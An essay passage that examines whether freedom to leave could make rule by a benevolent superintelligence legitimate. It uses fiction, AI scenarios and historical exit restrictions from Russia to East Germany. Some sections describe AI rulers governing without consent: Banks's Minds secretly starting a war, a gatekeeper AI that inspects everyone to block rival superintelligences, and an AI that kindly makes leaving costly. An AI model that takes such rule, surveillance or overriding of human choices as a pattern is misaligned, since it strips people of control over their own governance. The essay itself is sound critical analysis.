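Even if the AI ignores departures, they might affect how well the remaining residents can argue with it. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman recalled that one of his main aims had been to correct economists for trusting competition and overlooking what complaint could do. His 1970 book had used state schools to show how easy exit removes the people who complain best. When a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about education and can afford the fees move their children to a private school, so the state school loses the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it.

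In the same book, Hirschman also argues the opposite, that complaints work best when the person complaining might otherwise leave, although he adds that "the threat of exit must be credible, particularly when it most counts". A husband who knows that his wife has savings, a job and a lawyer is more likely to listen to her than one who knows she has nowhere to go, and he may change his behaviour before she mentions leaving.

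Taylor thinks both effects are real and that which one is stronger depends on how much it costs to leave. When leaving first becomes possible, only the best-off people can afford it, and the most vulnerable lose their most capable defenders. If the cost keeps falling, the vulnerable can eventually leave too, or at least threaten to, and they may end up safer than when no one could leave. He concludes that governments should reduce the cost further, especially for the poor.

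*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later article on Hirschman's legacy, agrees that the middle of the range is dangerous but draws a less hopeful lesson. It argues that people with no way out are often powerful because they organise. If a dictator multiplies the price of water by five, nobody can do without water or find a cheaper supply, so even people who have never protested before may all do so at once. The dictator may also learn from the protest how much they can bear. If there are a few expensive alternatives, some people pay for one, others put up with the price, and too few are left for a mass protest. On this view, a reform that makes leaving only somewhat easier can reduce people's influence.

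Ana's region seems to be in that middle range. The car is free, but everything else about leaving is hard. The hydrologist who could check the AI's figures for the dam probably has job offers abroad, and Ana does not. If the hydrologist leaves, Ana loses the neighbour best able to find a mistake in those figures.

Under a human government, that could decide whether the valley survives. It matters less under the AI, because protest usually works by frightening a ruler or informing it. Two million people cannot frighten the AI, and it may already know what they think. Good arguments can still persuade it, but the hydrologist's departure would harm Ana only if the hydrologist could have found an error that a superintelligence had missed.

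These accounts of how exit affects voice are better as warnings than as predictions. *Exit, voice and loyalty* (2000), a review of the research that followed Hirschman's book, called the results "somewhat disappointing". It attributed this to exit, voice and loyalty each covering several different things, which researchers had to separate before testing how one affected another.

### The terms for those who stay

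Republicans have a further objection that would apply even if leaving were easy and safe. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that employers can dominate workers who are free to leave any firm, and even workers whose basic income would let them give up employment altogether. A worker who can resign may still have no influence over how the firm treats those who remain. Nien-hê Hsieh, another republican whom Taylor discusses, concludes that workers need a way to dissent without leaving.

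Nineteenth-century labour republicans observed that a worker could leave any particular boss, but had to find another in order to eat because a privileged few owned the land and the tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the *Journal of United Labor*, which complained that he could not produce "without giving himself a boss, or master". If a different superintelligence governed each country, Ana would be in much the same position. She could choose which one ruled her, and competition might lead them all to treat her well, but she could not live anywhere under a government that people controlled.

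Taylor could reply that real competition would force these rulers to look after people's interests. That is a reasonable argument about human governments that need taxpayers, but he would have to explain what rulers that need nobody would be competing for.

Lovett's theory still seems right about some of the people in the region. The young engineer has work waiting in three countries and, we can suppose, a passport that the AI cannot cancel. She is like a guest in a hotel, and it would be odd to call the AI her master. No amount of money towards moving could put Ana in that position, because she wants to keep growing apples in the valley, and if she leaves, the AI still decides whether to flood it.

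## Imagined societies run by AI that people may leave

The young engineer can leave Ana's ruler because other countries want her and the AI governs none of them. Writers who imagine rule by a superintelligence usually have it govern the whole Earth, which leaves no such countries to move to. People in these societies can instead move around within the AI's territory, refuse its help or leave for another star.

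These stories are thought experiments. An author can stipulate that travel is free and the ruler is kind, so a story can show whether an arrangement would still be objectionable without any practical difficulties. It can't show that a real AI would be kind or that people would remain free to leave.

These imagined societies differ most in what a person can leave. In some, she can leave her community but remains under the same AI. In others, she can give up the AI's services, such as its hospitals, but still lives where it can give her orders. In others still, she can move somewhere the AI has no power over her.

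### Leaving a community

The physicist Max Tegmark describes about a dozen possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017). In one, which he calls the benevolent dictator, a single AI runs the Earth and has divided it into sectors for different tastes. These include sectors for scholars, artists, hedonists, religious believers and people who love wilderness. There is also a prison sector. Everyone outside the prison may move between sectors whenever they like, with very little effort.

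In every sector, the AI forbids people to hurt anyone else, make weapons or try to create a rival superintelligence. Each sector adds its own rules, and a person who breaks one may choose between the local punishment and permanent banishment. In Tegmark's example, two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. The AI lets them choose between going to jail and leaving for good. If they leave, they won't see their old friends again unless the friends leave too.

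The right to leave keeps the women out of jail, but it hardly makes the law against them fair, since exile is itself a heavy punishment. The AI shares responsibility with the sector because it carries out every sentence, including those imposed under local law. Wherever the women go, they will wear a bracelet or an implant through which the AI can watch, sedate or kill them. Most people in the story approve of the arrangement.

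Three years earlier, Scott Alexander described a gentler version without AI. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a wizard brings a map of undiscovered islands and offers a free ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Puritans, libertarians and communists all leave to live as they please. Alexander adds a central government, called UniGov, to stop the islands from fighting or polluting one another. UniGov also protects the freedom to leave by making sure that children on every island learn about the other islands and can go to them when they are old enough.

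Alexander thus gives the guarantor the job Kukathas was afraid to give it. A superintelligence might do it extremely well. It could send every child a patient teacher who spoke her dialect, find her a family on another island and get her there safely. Meliha, who was trapped because her community had taught her nothing useful, would have somewhere to go and a way to earn a living there.

That would be a great improvement on the present world, where most people who need such protection don't have it. But it would protect people only from their neighbours, and they couldn't escape UniGov by moving, because it is on every island.

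### Living without the AI's services

The best-known fictional society run by benevolent machines is the Culture, a spacefaring civilisation in the novels of Iain M. Banks. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and artificial worlds, and nobody there is poor or has to work. Some people who build AI see the Culture as close to a goal. According to Parekh, Elon Musk calls the novels the best picture of an AI future, and Amodei once named the Culture as the closest picture of a good future with AI.

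Banks explained how the Culture works in an essay, *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994). Anyone may call a vote on any issue, everyone the result would affect may vote, and machines mostly carry out the decision. There are hardly any laws. A murderer gets a "slap-drone", a robot that follows him to make sure he never kills again.

The Culture's citizens, then, formally have much more voice than Ana, but in the novels Minds sometimes act without their consent. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds secretly, and without a vote, provokes a war with the Affront, a cruel species whose society they want to reform. Another Mind breaks the taboo on reading people's thoughts, and the other Minds punish it with a rude nickname.

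In Banks's novella *The State of the Art*, Dervley Linter visits Earth in 1977 with a Culture expedition and decides to stay. His ship lets him remain and have his body's improvements removed. He gives up a life of three or four centuries, and muggers soon kill him in New York.

Linter's death shows how much a person gives up by refusing a superintelligence's help. The better its medicine becomes, the more people lose by living without it, even if nobody has set out to penalise them.

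A defender of handover could say that the only freedom a government needs to give people is the freedom Linter has. On this view the state is a service provider, like a water company. People want clean water at a fair price and the option to cancel, and few want to run the company themselves.

A reader commenting on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, gives this view some support. The reader distinguishes having agency over your own life from whether any humans control society's biggest decisions. Most people already have no real share in political power, the reader points out, yet many of them still run their own lives. Under a benevolent "Emperor Claudius", the reader adds, they could plausibly live more freely than they do now. Teslo, by contrast, thinks even the optimistic visions leave little room for human self-determination.

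The comment is right that daily life could be freer. An AI that abolished poverty would give most people more options than the vote ever has. But the AI is unlike a water company, because a customer who cancels her water no longer has to follow the company's rules. Even if Ana stopped using the AI's hospitals and schools and grew her own food, it would still govern her and flood her valley.

### Leaving the AI's reach

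On a planet, Banks argued, a state can surround a rebel town and starve it out. A government would have little power over rebels in space, because ships and space habitats have to be nearly self-sufficient and many of them can move. The government could attack, but it might destroy the habitat and lose everything the habitat would have contributed to the economy.

That last consideration would restrain an empire that lived on taxes, but not a superintelligence that needs nothing from its people.

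Some groups leave the Culture in the novels. When the Culture votes to fight a long war against the Idirans, a religious empire, the citizens who want no part in it break away. Another group, the Zetetic Elench, leaves because it wants to be changed by contact with other civilisations, whereas the Culture prefers to change them. These groups get further away than anyone in Tegmark's sectors could, because they take their own ships and Minds. The Culture lets them keep these Minds, which are superintelligences that look after them.

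*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, ends with departures on a much larger scale. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The American and Chinese governments delay for ten years a superintelligence that would otherwise have arrived in 2030. People eventually divide up space, and everyone receives a ticket worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, which they can settle or sell. Slavery and torture are forbidden everywhere. The scenario does not seem to explicitly include a right to leave a settlement, though it would be a natural addition.

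Even the short list of prohibitions needs somebody to interpret it. In the scenario, advanced AI might need to think a good deal to work out exactly what counts as torture. The AI Futures Project thinks that by that stage people should mostly hand such problems to AIs. The settlers would therefore live by rules that an AI had interpreted, very far from anyone with whom they could dispute the interpretation.

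Readers of the scenario disagree about whether settlers' fixed beliefs would last. Some expect dogma to fade, because no religion has stayed the same for even a few thousand years. They add that agreeing to tolerate one another has worked better than fighting over who is right. Critics reply that earlier believers had no superintelligent help. A settler could tell his AI to keep him faithful for ever, his neighbours might do the same to prove they were just as devout, and the custom could spread without anybody planning it.

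 The critics have the better of this exchange, because the historical record covers only faiths that had no such protection.

One possible remedy is a universal rule against permanent commitments by people who don't know what they are giving up. To enforce it, somebody would have to monitor every settlement for as long as it lasted, checking that people who made such commitments knew what they were giving up.

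Mistakes in a plan like this would also be hard to undo. A government on Earth can redraw a boundary or repeal a law, but nobody can call back a ship that left centuries ago at close to the speed of light. The scenario's policy of making AI research fully public has the same drawback. Critics object that people might use published techniques to strengthen models that anyone can already download. No later government could make people forget those techniques, and settlers could take them along.

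### Liberty by permission

Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, argues that nobody could stop the AI from taking away any of these freedoms. If people still have civil liberties after the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI), he writes, it will "only be because the controllers of ASI allow us to have them".

The objection is clearest when people hand over the most power. Parekh illustrates the range of handovers with five visions: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Under the last, the godlike AI that Alexander seems to favour, people would have a right to leave only if the AI chose to grant it. A benevolent AI might well do so, knowing that many people badly want to be left alone. But they would have that right in the same way that Ana has her free car ride.

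Dickens has an answer to anyone who says that liberty has always depended on permission, because an army could abolish it in any country at any time. Power today is spread fairly evenly, and the most powerful person in the world has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. A superintelligence, unlike a general, would not need thousands of soldiers to go along with it.

Parekh expects billions of AIs working for eight billion people instead of one AI ruling them. Dickens doubts that this will happen by itself, because whoever builds the first superintelligence may decide not to share it. He sketches a gradual route:

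1. Give everyone an AI assistant that is clever but not superintelligent.
2. Build a slightly better one, too weak to defeat all the existing assistants combined.
3. Give everyone the better one, and repeat.

A developer that kept the new model for itself would risk a fight with the rest of the world, which it would lose. Dickens gives the plan perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of working, and would much rather pause frontier AI development.

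If the plan worked, people could leave an AI ruler much as the Elench leave the Culture, and have their own protectors. But Dickens points out that even this plan needs a binding international agreement, monitoring of AI chips, and something like a remote kill switch on every data centre. A world with no single ruler would still have to stop anyone from racing ahead in AI development, and people could not opt out of those controls.

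### The rival nobody may build

A benevolent superintelligence would have strong reasons to forbid rival superintelligences, as Tegmark's dictator does in every sector. Dickens warns that if attacking is easier than defending, one malicious person with a superintelligence could do catastrophic damage. Several superintelligences with different goals might go to war, or threaten to torture people to get their way and then carry out the threat.

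The ban has to cover people who have left, since a rival built outside the border is as dangerous as one built inside. Nor could the AI exempt communities that seem harmless. Suppose each departing community has a one-in-a-thousand chance, per century, of building something that could overpower everyone else. With ten communities, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 per cent. With a thousand, it is

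1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

So the more generously the AI lets people go, the more closely it has to watch them.

Distance makes the problem worse. Suppose a settlement lies at distance *d*, signals travel at the speed of light *c*, and the AI's fleet travels at speed *v*. The AI can stop a rival there only if building it takes longer, from the first visible sign, than

*d*/*c* + *d*/*v*.

Light from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, takes a little over four years to reach Earth. A fleet travelling there at half the speed of light would need about eight and a half more. If the settlers could finish in less than about thirteen years, the ruling AI's fleet would arrive too late. They might finish much sooner if their own AI could design its successors. A cautious ruler would therefore put a guard on the settlers' ship or stop it from leaving.

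How much the guard would restrict people depends on why they wanted to leave. Three hundred farmers who want to live with horses and ploughs pose no danger for generations, so a visit every ten years might be enough. But the young engineer may want to leave because she thinks one AI shouldn't hold all the power and hopes to build another, and the AI would have to stop her.

For a republican, the AI would dominate the farmers even if it never inspected them. They could escape its power only if they had something strong enough to hold it off, and the AI forbids anything that strong as a dangerous rival. The Elench are free of the Culture because the Culture does not enforce this rule against them.

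People could try to avoid the problem by building an AI that could use its power only to stop rivals. The farmers would then have little to fear and no need for a protector. But as Rost found, nobody yet knows how to make such a limit hold against a superintelligence. Settlers could also leave so fast and go so far that the AI never caught up. Their exit would be complete, but it would expose everyone else to the danger the ban was meant to prevent.

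### Is an inspector a ruler?

Tegmark also imagines a gatekeeper, a superintelligence built to prevent anyone from creating another one while interfering as little as it can. People in this future govern themselves in every other respect, although some technology stays out of their reach forever.

That can reasonably be called government, because the farmers have no say in it and the AI can't let them withdraw. International inspectors visit nuclear plants in Japan to check that nobody is diverting material for weapons, and no one thinks that the inspectors rule Japan. But Japan agreed to the inspections, has a say in the agency that carries them out, and may withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice.

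The gatekeeper might instead appeal to self-defence. You may stop a neighbour from building a bomb in his shed without becoming his ruler. The same reasoning would cover an AI that destroyed a rival as somebody was about to switch it on. But it doesn't justify searching every shed in the street for ever, deciding which tools are too dangerous to own, and punishing people who lock the door, because doing all that amounts to making and enforcing law.

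Nozick reached a similar result in part I of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The strongest protection agency in a territory forbids people who haven't joined it to enforce their own rights by risky methods, and compensates them by protecting them too. Nozick says the agency has then become a state, and these people live under it. The farmers are in much the same position, except that they moved away to avoid being ruled.

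So the gatekeeper does rule, but over very little, and its job may be hard to keep that small. If methods that need less computing power let people build a superintelligence with ordinary computers, counting specialised chips would no longer be enough. The gatekeeper would have to inspect every laptop, and perhaps read the mathematicians' letters.

There may be a sound case for this power. Raz could argue that people have strong reason to avoid extinction and are more likely to avoid it by obeying the AI than by relying on their own judgment. But freedom to leave cannot justify this power, because nobody may leave this part of the AI's rule.

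### Children born outside

Suppose Ana's son grows up, moves to the farmers' valley and has a daughter there. He chose to give up the AI's medicine and accepted its inspections as a condition of leaving, but his daughter agreed to neither. By Locke's reasoning, a father can't bind his child to a government, so the terms he accepted give the AI no authority over her. She didn't consent by staying under its rule either, because her family had left it.

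When she is six, she develops leukaemia, which the AI could cure in an afternoon. If it respects her parents' wish to be left alone, she will die because of a decision they made before she was born, but if it sends a doctor against their wishes, it will be governing the valley again. Ordinary states face this choice when parents refuse a blood transfusion for a child, and courts often order the treatment. But those parents live inside the state's territory and have never claimed to have left it.

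Her schooling raises the same difficulty over a longer time. Tegmark's AI gives all children a basic education, in which they learn that they may move to other sectors, and UniGov does something similar. Without a teacher from outside, the girl may never learn that people live much longer in a society across the hills. But her parents then have to put up with a teacher from the government they left, who describes its hospitals truthfully and may well persuade her to go.

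Sending the teacher is the better choice, for the same reason that Baccarini and Perhat wanted every child to learn about other ways of life. Sending a doctor to a dying child is even easier to defend. A community with children can therefore never be wholly outside the AI's protection, unless some human authority takes over these visits.

A settler with a large computer could also create a million digital people, hidden from everyone else, and treat them as he pleased. Dickens observes that a liberal order does not automatically benefit beings who can't assert their rights, such as farm animals today. Digital people could not walk to the border or ask for a car. To enforce even the ban on slavery and torture for them, the AI would have to inspect the settler's computers, however far away he had taken them.

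## Historical cases: states and landlords that allowed departure at a price

A novelist can stipulate that a ruler will always let people leave, but real rulers had to keep deciding whether to allow it, often while losing people they wanted to keep. In five cases from Russia, Germany and the United States, over five centuries, people could leave if they could bear the cost.

### Two weeks in November

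In 1497 Ivan III, the grand prince of Moscow, issued a law code that let peasants change landlords once a year. Under Article 57 of *The Sudebnik of 1497*, they could move in the week before or the week after the autumn St George's Day, 26 November.

A peasant who wanted to leave first had to pay for the house he had been living in. The full charge was one rouble in open country and half a rouble in the forest. He owed a quarter of it for each year he had lived there, up to the full amount after four years. For comparison, a man who ploughed up the boundary of a lord's land was flogged and had to pay a rouble. A peasant who was still on the same estate after five years might have been content, or he might have been unable to afford the charge.

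Historians disagree about whether the article was meant to guarantee the peasant's right to leave or to make leaving harder. On one view, monasteries chose the date because few families would want to set out at the start of a Russian winter. On another, the article was meant to restrain monasteries that had been luring peasants away from other landowners. Whatever its purpose, it prohibited peasants from leaving outside a two-week period each year.

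A new code in 1550 kept peasants' right to leave around St George's Day but raised the fee and added a tax. War, famine and the terror of Ivan IV then emptied many estates, and the small landholders who served in the tsar's cavalry could not equip themselves without peasants to work their land. In 1581 Ivan introduced "forbidden years", in which peasants could not leave even around St George's Day. He meant the ban to be temporary, but it became permanent. In 1597 a decree gave landlords five years to recover a runaway.

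The law code of 1649, the *Sobornoe Ulozhenie*, abolished that time limit. Officials now had to return runaways, with their wives, children, belongings and grain, however long ago they had fled. Anyone who took in a runaway after the code came into force owed the old landlord ten roubles for each year the runaway stayed. If an unmarried woman ran away and then married, her husband had to go back with her. Russian serfs did not regain the freedom to leave their landlords until 1861.

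### Sell up and go

The German right to leave began as a way to prevent civil war. During the Reformation, the princes of the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German states, claimed the power to decide their subjects' religion and then had to deal with those who refused to convert. According to the historian Robert Selig's *The Idea and Practice of the Ius Emigrandi*, the Empire had granted Catholics a right to leave Protestant territories by 1530, revoked it in 1544 and restored it in 1548.

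The Peace of Augsburg gave both Catholics and Lutherans the right to emigrate in 1555. Under the *Resolution of the Imperial Diet of Augsburg, 1555*, people who wanted to move "by reason of their religion" could sell their property, pay the customary dues and settle elsewhere with their families. The peace did not cover Calvinists or Anabaptists.

The reformers supported emigration partly because they opposed rebellion. Luther, Calvin and Zwingli all taught that subjects must not rebel against their rulers. Luther said in 1535 that Christians under a hostile government should sell everything and flee to another state. So for a Lutheran under a Catholic prince, leaving was a substitute for having any say in how he was ruled.

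The treaty also preserved the lords' traditional rights over their serfs. German History Intersections' *Ius emigrandi of the Religious Peace of Augsburg* concludes that serfs remained essentially excluded from the right to emigrate until 1648, while Selig counts them as included. Since a lord could still refuse to free a serf, inclusion would have meant little to a serf whose lord wanted to keep him.

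Free people soon found that leaving had become more expensive too. The treaty mentioned only dues that were already customary, but in 1556 the bishop of Würzburg, who ruled a Catholic state in what is now northern Bavaria, imposed a new tax on everyone who moved to a foreign territory. By the eighteenth century most of Würzburg's emigrants were poor people looking for land in Hungary or Russia. Selig, in *The Price of Freedom*, works out what some typical families would have paid:

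| Family of four | Property | Left after taxes and fees | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, from Bischofsheim | 100 florins | 80 florins | one-fifth |
| Free, from Iphofen | 30 florins | 15 florins | one-half |
| Serfs, from Hardheim | 100 florins | 68 florins | one-third |
| Serfs, from Hardheim | 25 florins | 8½ florins | two-thirds |

The poor lost the largest share of their property because several charges were flat fees. The last family in the table would have left for Hungary with about 8 florins, half the price of a cow. Serfs who left the state generally paid a percentage of their property for their freedom, 10 per cent for men and 15 per cent for women. Women paid more because children inherited serfdom from their mothers.

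The government treated emigrants according to whether it wanted to keep them. In 1724 it thought the country was overcrowded and was glad to see them go. It called them "slovenly people, burdened with debts and children". By the 1750s German rulers had come to think that a large population made a state rich and powerful. Würzburg raised its emigration tax from 2 per cent to 5 per cent in 1751, and 10 per cent became usual in the 1760s. Prince-Bishop Adam Friedrich von Seinsheim, elected in 1755, denied that his subjects had any right to emigrate, and his government issued about a dozen decrees against it in the 1760s. In 1768 an imperial decree banned emigration throughout the Empire.

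The bans did not work well. People climbed the town walls at night or quietly sold what they could carry. Selig studied 306 cases from the spring of 1764 and found that in about a quarter, the central government learned of the departure only afterward. The government refused permission to 44 applicants, and at least 11 left anyway. Local officials, who could see that their villages had too little land and work, reported that they knew of no emigration or had been ill for the past few weeks. After 1763 the countries that wanted settlers began to pay for travel and provide starting capital, which made up for much of what the taxes took.

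Legal protection helped the emigrants less. In 1723 one of the Empire's highest courts had ruled that denying subjects the right to emigrate was contrary to German liberty, but the court could not enforce its decisions against the king of Prussia.

### Free to come and go

Slavery ended in the United States in 1865, but Southern planters still needed people to pick cotton. In November of that year, Mississippi passed one of the first Black Codes, laws restricting the freed people. According to Digital History's *Mississippi Black Code*, a Black worker who quit before the end of his contract without good cause forfeited his wages for the year. Anyone could arrest him and take him back for a reward of five dollars plus ten cents a mile, which the employer could deduct from his wages. Anyone who knowingly gave him a job or a meal risked a fine of up to 200 dollars.

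The worker could leave when his contract ended, but he soon needed another. Mississippi Encyclopedia's *Black Codes* explains that the authorities could jail any Black person who had no written labour contract two weeks after New Year's Day, even someone in the middle of moving. According to The American Yawp's *Mississippi Black Code, 1865*, people convicted under the vagrancy law could be leased to their former enslavers. In practice, freed people had about two weeks in January to change employers, much as Russian peasants had had two weeks in November.

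Congress outlawed the Black Codes in 1866, but Southern states rewrote many of the restrictions to apply to workers of every race. Debt also kept people from leaving. A sharecropper borrowed seed and food against his next harvest, and if it was poor, he started the following year in debt to the planter. An Alabama law let courts treat quitting after an advance of wages as evidence of fraud, until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1911.

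Many freed people could not read and had no money for a train ticket, so they depended on recruiters called emigrant agents to tell them about jobs in other states and advance the fare. Planters asked their legislatures to stop the agents. Georgia charged each agent 100 dollars per county in 1876 and 500 dollars in 1877, more than two and a half times the average American's annual income (Prentice, Kónya and Prentice 2013, *Was the African American great migration delayed by outlawing emigrant agents?*). Bernstein (1996), in *The Law and Economics of Post-Civil War*, concludes that such laws "essentially banned interstate labor recruitment".

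One recruiter, Robert "Peg Leg" Williams, reportedly sent 2,500 people out of two Georgia counties in six weeks. Georgia arrested him, and he appealed, arguing that the tax restricted people's right to move between states. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the tax in *Williams v. Fears* (1900). Chief Justice Melville Fuller wrote that it affected the freedom to leave "only incidentally and remotely", because the labourer himself was still "free to come and go at pleasure".

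Kukathas makes the same distinction between having a freedom and how hard it is to use. That distinction poorly describes the situation of a sharecropper who cannot read, owes money and has never heard of a job outside his county. Prentice and colleagues found that the recruiter laws had no direct effect on how many people left, so the tax may have mattered less than poverty, debt and the lack of jobs in the North.

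In 1910 about 379,000 Black people born in the South were living in the North. By 1930 there were nearly 1.3 million. Many left during the First World War, when Northern factories were short of workers, and Southern officials tried to stop them. In 1916 police in Savannah surrounded the railway station and arrested more than a hundred Black people for loitering, including a man who had gone in to cash a cheque. Montgomery, Alabama, made it a crime to persuade anyone to leave the city for a job, punishable by up to six months' hard labour. Newspapers and public speakers warned that the Northern winter would give people pneumonia. The arrests seem to have made people more determined to go.

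Planters in parts of Mississippi then raised wages by 10 to 25 per cent, and occasionally doubled them. In Bolivar County, a committee of twelve white and five Black men reported that people were leaving because of mobs, dishonest accounts at the end of the farming year and bad schools. A public meeting there agreed to put 25,000 dollars towards an agricultural high school. Black residents, most of whom could not vote, had won these concessions by leaving.

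### A bill for an education

The Soviet Union recognised no general freedom to emigrate, but in the early 1970s it began to let more people go, mainly Jews with an invitation from relatives in Israel. About 32,000 Jews left in 1972.

An applicant needed a reference from his employer, so he had to reveal that he wanted to leave before he knew whether he could. Many applicants lost their jobs. If the authorities then refused them permission, they became "refuseniks", who might wait years without proper work and risk prosecution for "parasitism" because they were unemployed.

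In August 1972 the Soviet government decreed that emigrants with a higher education had to repay its cost. This "diploma tax" ranged from about 4,500 to more than 12,000 roubles, with a further charge for advanced degrees. The average wage was about 130 roubles a month, so a graduate owed roughly three to eight years' pay. Emigrants to Israel already had to pay about 900 roubles for an exit visa and the loss of their citizenship.

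The government had a case, because it had paid for these degrees, and Nozick thought it a hard question whether a community could keep a doctor it had trained. But the doctor in his example had promised to stay. Soviet students had made no such promise and had no private universities to choose instead. The state also usually assigned them to a job for their first few years after graduation, so many had already given something in return for their education.

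The tax caused an outcry abroad. In the United States, Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed withholding normal trade terms from communist countries that blocked emigration or charged heavily for it. The Soviet government stopped collecting the tax in the spring of 1973, before Congress had passed their amendment. But people still had no right to leave, and the government could refuse anyone permission. Jewish emigration fell to about 13,000 in 1975, rose to 51,000 in 1979, when the government wanted better relations with the United States, and dropped below 1,000 by 1984.

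### Leaving through Berlin

East Germany sealed its border with West Germany in 1952, but people could still take a local train from East Berlin to West Berlin. Leaving without permission was illegal, and from 1957 it was punishable by up to three years in prison. People travelled with very little so the police would not suspect them, and left behind their homes, furniture and usually their savings.

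East Germans who left could count on somewhere to go, which is rare, because West Germany regarded them as its own citizens and helped them find work and housing. About 2.7 million people moved west between 1949 and 1961, from a country of about 18 million. Roughly half of those who moved were under 25, and thousands were doctors, teachers and engineers. In August 1961 the East German government closed the crossing to West Berlin and began to build the Berlin Wall, where at least 140 people died over the next 28 years.

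East Germany also sold departures. Between 1963 and 1989, West Germany paid it to release more than 33,000 political prisoners, most of whom went west, at prices that rose to nearly 96,000 marks per prisoner.

Hirschman reconsidered his theory in light of these events in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993). His earlier argument that easy departure weakens complaint fitted most of East Germany's history. A Polish dissident who wanted a different life had to try to change Poland, while an East German dissident could hope to reach a different Germany. The East German government also sometimes expelled its critics. The Wall did little to revive protest, because the same police suppressed both protest and escape.

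In 1989 departures and protest began to reinforce each other. Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans in September, and thousands of others crowded into the West German embassy in Prague. Families had previously planned their departures in secret, but now their neighbours could watch people leaving on West German television. Hirschman argued that this shocked people who had put up with the government for years and had no wish to go. Seeing so many young people leave convinced them that something had to change. In Leipzig some demonstrators shouted that they wanted to get out, and others began to answer, "We're staying here." About 70,000 people marched there on 9 October, and the Wall opened a month later.

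So departures can provoke those who stay into speaking up, as well as remove people who would have spoken. The marches succeeded because the government could not count on Soviet tanks to intervene or on its own forces to shoot.

### Making people pay without locking the door

Most of these methods would be open to Ana's ruler even if it never closed the border.

If the AI offered its car for only two weeks a year, Ana might have to choose between leaving and bringing in her harvest. She could also miss her chance because her mother was ill during those two weeks.

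Some rulers have treated the price of leaving as a debt for past benefits. Russian peasants who left paid for the house they had lived in, and Soviet graduates who emigrated paid for their degrees. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens arguing similarly that he owes them obedience for his upbringing. This reasoning becomes more dangerous with a more generous ruler, because the debt grows with the benefits. After thirteen years with the best teacher in history, Ana's son might owe more than he could repay in a lifetime, all of it for things that had done him good.

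Some states made leaving harder by charging the people who helped. Mississippi fined anyone who fed a runaway worker, and Georgia taxed recruiters but not the labourers they recruited. The AI could likewise leave a resident alone and penalise the cousin across the border who offers her a room. It could then truthfully say that no law stopped her from leaving, even though it had made leaving harder.

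**Asking to leave can be risky.** The refuseniks suffered for applying, whether or not they ever left. Ana has to request her free car from the ruler she wants to leave, so her request reveals that she wants to go. Even if the ruler never punishes anybody for asking, people who fear that it might will keep quiet. A public bus would be safer, because nobody has to explain why they are taking it.

Rulers can discourage people from leaving by frightening them about the alternative. Southern newspapers could exaggerate the danger of pneumonia in the North, but letters from relatives in Chicago contradicted them. An AI that controlled the post could stop such letters.

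### Who could take the right away?

Once departures began to harm them, four of the five sets of rulers stopped people from leaving or tried to. Russia did so in stages over 68 years, from the first forbidden years to the code of 1649. The princes of the Holy Roman Empire revoked a right to emigrate in 1544 and banned emigration again in the 1760s. East Germany shut its last crossing almost overnight. The Soviet government dropped its tax but cut the number of people it allowed to leave. Only the Southern states left the right formally intact, and they had no power to repeal the federal constitution.

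Four out of five is not a reliable estimate of how often rulers do this. These cases are famous partly because rulers and subjects fought over departure, and fewer historians would study a country where people came and went without trouble.

The cases provide more evidence about what protected people. Russian peasants had nobody above the tsar to appeal to, and they lost the right to leave for two centuries. German emigrants had the protection of a treaty and a court, but they got more practical help from foreign recruiters who paid their way. The threat of American trade sanctions helped to end the Soviet diploma tax, and a decision by the Hungarian government let East Germans out. In Mississippi, a federal marshal reportedly arrested a local police chief who had delayed a train full of people going north.

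In each of those cases the help came from someone the ruler did not control. Rivalry between rulers could also work against people who wanted to leave. In Russia, landowners who were losing peasants to richer estates pressed the tsar to stop the peasants from leaving. A right to leave therefore needs a guarantor who is strong enough to enforce it and does not profit from making people stay.

### When the ruler does not need the people

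These rulers tried to keep people because they needed them, and none was benevolent in the way Ana's ruler is. The historical record therefore gives little reason to expect a superintelligence that needs nobody to close the border from the same motive.

A superintelligent ruler might make leaving difficult out of kindness. Seinsheim defended his policy by arguing that a growing population made his subjects better off, and East Germany called its Wall a protection against fascism. Their kindness was doubtful, but an AI could be sincere and have a stronger case. If its medicine gave people an extra forty years of life, everyone who moved away for good would probably die decades earlier than they had to. A ruler that cared about them would be strongly tempted to make leaving difficult, and might feel less shame about it than a planter who was only protecting his crop.

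Of these cases, Würzburg in 1724 comes closest to a ruler that did not need its people, because its government was happy for the poor to leave. It still took its taxes from anyone with property. Many of the poor could not find a state that would admit them. Prussia and Hungary wanted settlers with money and turned the destitute away, and as a matter of principle no state would readmit emigrants whom their destination had refused. When Prussia began to demand proof of property, Würzburg banned emigration there because it did not want to lose subjects who had property.

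People a ruler can easily do without may therefore need the right to return even more than the right to leave. Ana's ruler has promised her a car to the border but has not promised to let her back in if the next country turns her away.

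## Well-meaning rule that people could leave: Pullman, religious colonies, kibbutzim and Iceland

Many dissatisfied residents left the town of Pullman, Illinois, and then moved back because they missed what it had given them. Its owner, the railway-car manufacturer George Pullman, wanted working families to have better homes than they could find elsewhere, and any tenant could take a train to Chicago and not return. Pullman was much closer to Ana's ruler than the tsars or the bishops of Würzburg were. So were the elders of some religious colonies and the elected officers of Israeli kibbutzim. The chieftains of medieval Iceland were not especially kind, but their followers could leave more easily than almost any other subjects in history.

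### A model town on the prairie

Pullman's company began building the town in 1880 on nearly empty land about ten miles from Chicago, and within four years more than 8,000 people lived there. The economist Richard Ely spent ten days asking questions and described what he learned in *Pullman* (1885). Even the cheapest flats had water and gas. The streets were clean, and a library held 6,000 books. About seven residents in a thousand died each year, compared with fifteen in the rest of the district. Injured workers usually drew full pay until they recovered, and the company found a janitor's job for a man who had become partly paralysed.

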